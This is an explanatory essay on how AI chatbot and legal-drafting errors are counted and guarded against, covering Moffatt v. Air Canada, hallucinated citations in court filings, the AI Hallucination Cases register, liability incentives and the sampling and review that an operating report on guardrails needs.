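In November 2022, a customer whose grandmother had just died asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

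The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so a groundedness check that compared the two should have found the contradiction. The decision does not show whether Air Canada had such a check, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used an LLM. Some older chatbots, such as the one described in Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026), matched typed questions to a fixed set of phrases. If Air Canada's worked that way, the missing safeguard was a check of the stored answers against the current policy.

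In the second case, *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, an AI legal research tool sold with Westlaw. The court had become suspicious partly because one file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs cited real cases but contained three false quotations and misrepresented two rulings. For example, they stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when it had upheld the ruling.

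A member of staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. The lawyer worked on it for six hours but admitted that he hadn't properly verified it, and false quotations and misstated rulings remained. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of errors by RAG systems. The court did not examine whether CoCounsel had searched for the quoted rulings while drafting or checked the draft afterwards. A text search would have exposed the false quotations, but not the misstated rulings.

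According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), CoCounsel's original developer, Casetext, claimed in 2023 that its controls kept the product from making up facts. The current product dates from August 2025, so neither that claim nor the error rates in the Stanford audit apply directly to the version in this case.

In the third case, self-review replaced a human check. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were either absent from the rulings or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

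The clerk's review had worked, but nobody repeated it after the revision. It is unclear whether Claude could look up the rulings. If it couldn't, it had no reliable way to replace a false quotation with a real one.

### Counting false citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public register of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It had 99 entries in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most entries concern invented citations, but the register also includes false quotations and other fabricated material.

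*AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin explains that the register doesn't cover all uses of AI in court filings. The number of such uses is unknown, so the 2,334 entries can't be used to calculate a rate. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the register.

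Detection also varies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, and judges don't mention all the ones they find. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. A court that publishes its decisions online and checks every citation could therefore have more entries than one that receives worse filings.

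Nor can the register show which tools are safer. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026:

| Tool recorded | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| ChatGPT or another GPT model | about 57 |
| Products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel and Lexis | roughly 30–40 |
| Claude | 14 |

In nearly four fifths of these entries, the tool the lawyer used is unknown. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable, but that conclusion requires figures on how often lawyers use each tool. Suppose there are 57 entries for ChatGPT and 35 for legal products. If lawyers prepared 100,000 filings with ChatGPT and 20,000 with legal products, the legal products would have about three times as many entries per filing as ChatGPT. They would have about a third as many if the number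 of filings prepared with them were 200,000 instead.

Trends are also hard to interpret. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. AI use among lawyers seems to be growing, which would make a fall in cases more impressive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

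The recent counts are incomplete. The register grew by 150 entries between 10 October and the date of Robert's article, but by then it listed only 117 for the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the new entries therefore belong to earlier periods, so the third quarter's total may keep rising. Errors may also be getting harder to spot, if false quotations from real cases are replacing invented cases.

Other collections of incidents have the same gap. After a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, OpenAI said it had previously banned the suspect's ChatGPT account, according to the AI Incident Database. Automatic checks had reportedly flagged chats about gun violence, and OpenAI had reviewed them but did not alert the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat. The filter apparently worked, and the dispute is about what the company did next. To judge whether OpenAI should alert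 the police more readily, we would need to know how many other users it had flagged for similar chats and how many of them were dangerous.

### How liability encourages guardrails

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's statements and that the customer could have found the right policy elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company must take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, whether on a web page or through a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of its website against another. The decision doesn't bind American courts, as Mondaq notes, but it applies the ordinary rules about careless misstatements to a chatbot.

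A company can therefore lose money when its chatbot gives wrong answers, which gives it more reason to use groundedness checks and limit what the chatbot may promise. A disclaimer may offer less protection. According to Mondaq, a general warning may carry little weight if the chatbot can access customers' accounts, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person.

A company can also be liable when every sentence its chatbot writes is true. A bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" may have started a legal process with a deadline. If the chatbot replies but doesn't forward the message, a hallucination check won't catch the failure. The bank needs a rule for recognising such messages and sending them to the right department.

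The strength of this incentive depends on how many people claim. Suppose a hotel chain's assistant wrongly promises an extra €180 to each of 500 guests a year. Honouring every promise would cost €90,000, but if only one guest in twenty pursues a claim and wins, the chain pays €4,500. A guardrail costing €20,000 a year would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, unless the chain counts lost goodwill.

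Legal responsibility may also fall on someone other than the tool's developer. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit denied the lawyer payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, but imposed no penalty on the maker of CoCounsel. A ruling like this gives lawyers a strong reason to check their filings, but it affects the vendor mainly through customers who demand a more reliable product.

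### What an operating report should contain

A useful report would give the number of conversations as well as the number of errors, and would be based on people checking a random sample. Suppose an assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. Reviewers read 1,000 at random before the company adds a guardrail and find 40 with a serious error, or 4%. They read another 1,000 afterwards and find four, or 0.4%. The measured rate has fallen by 90%, and the true rate afterwards is probably between about 0.1% and 1%. With samples of only 100, they might find four errors before and none after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

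The company should sample blocked answers separately. If the guardrail passes 10,000 conversations a month to staff, and reviewers find that 80 of 200 sampled answers were fine, customers wait unnecessarily for a person in about 4,000 conversations a month. Reviewing only blocked answers would reveal false alarms but none of the errors that got through. Anthropic's test of its classifiers on real traffic gave an overall flag rate but did not separate false alarms from correct flags.

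Reviewers should not know which version produced an answer, and the report should include the instructions they followed and how often they agreed. A language model can help review more conversations if people keep checking its verdicts. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes labelling sampled outputs by hand every few weeks to check them. Dropbox engineers also reviewed 5–10% of the results from a standard set of tests for each release.

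Finally, the report needs the dates on which the company changed the model, the system prompt, the documents or the filter settings. If it added a filter on 1 March and switched to a better model on 10 March, comparing February with April can't separate their effects. Keeping a random share of users on the old version for a few weeks would separate them, if the old version is safe enough to leave running.
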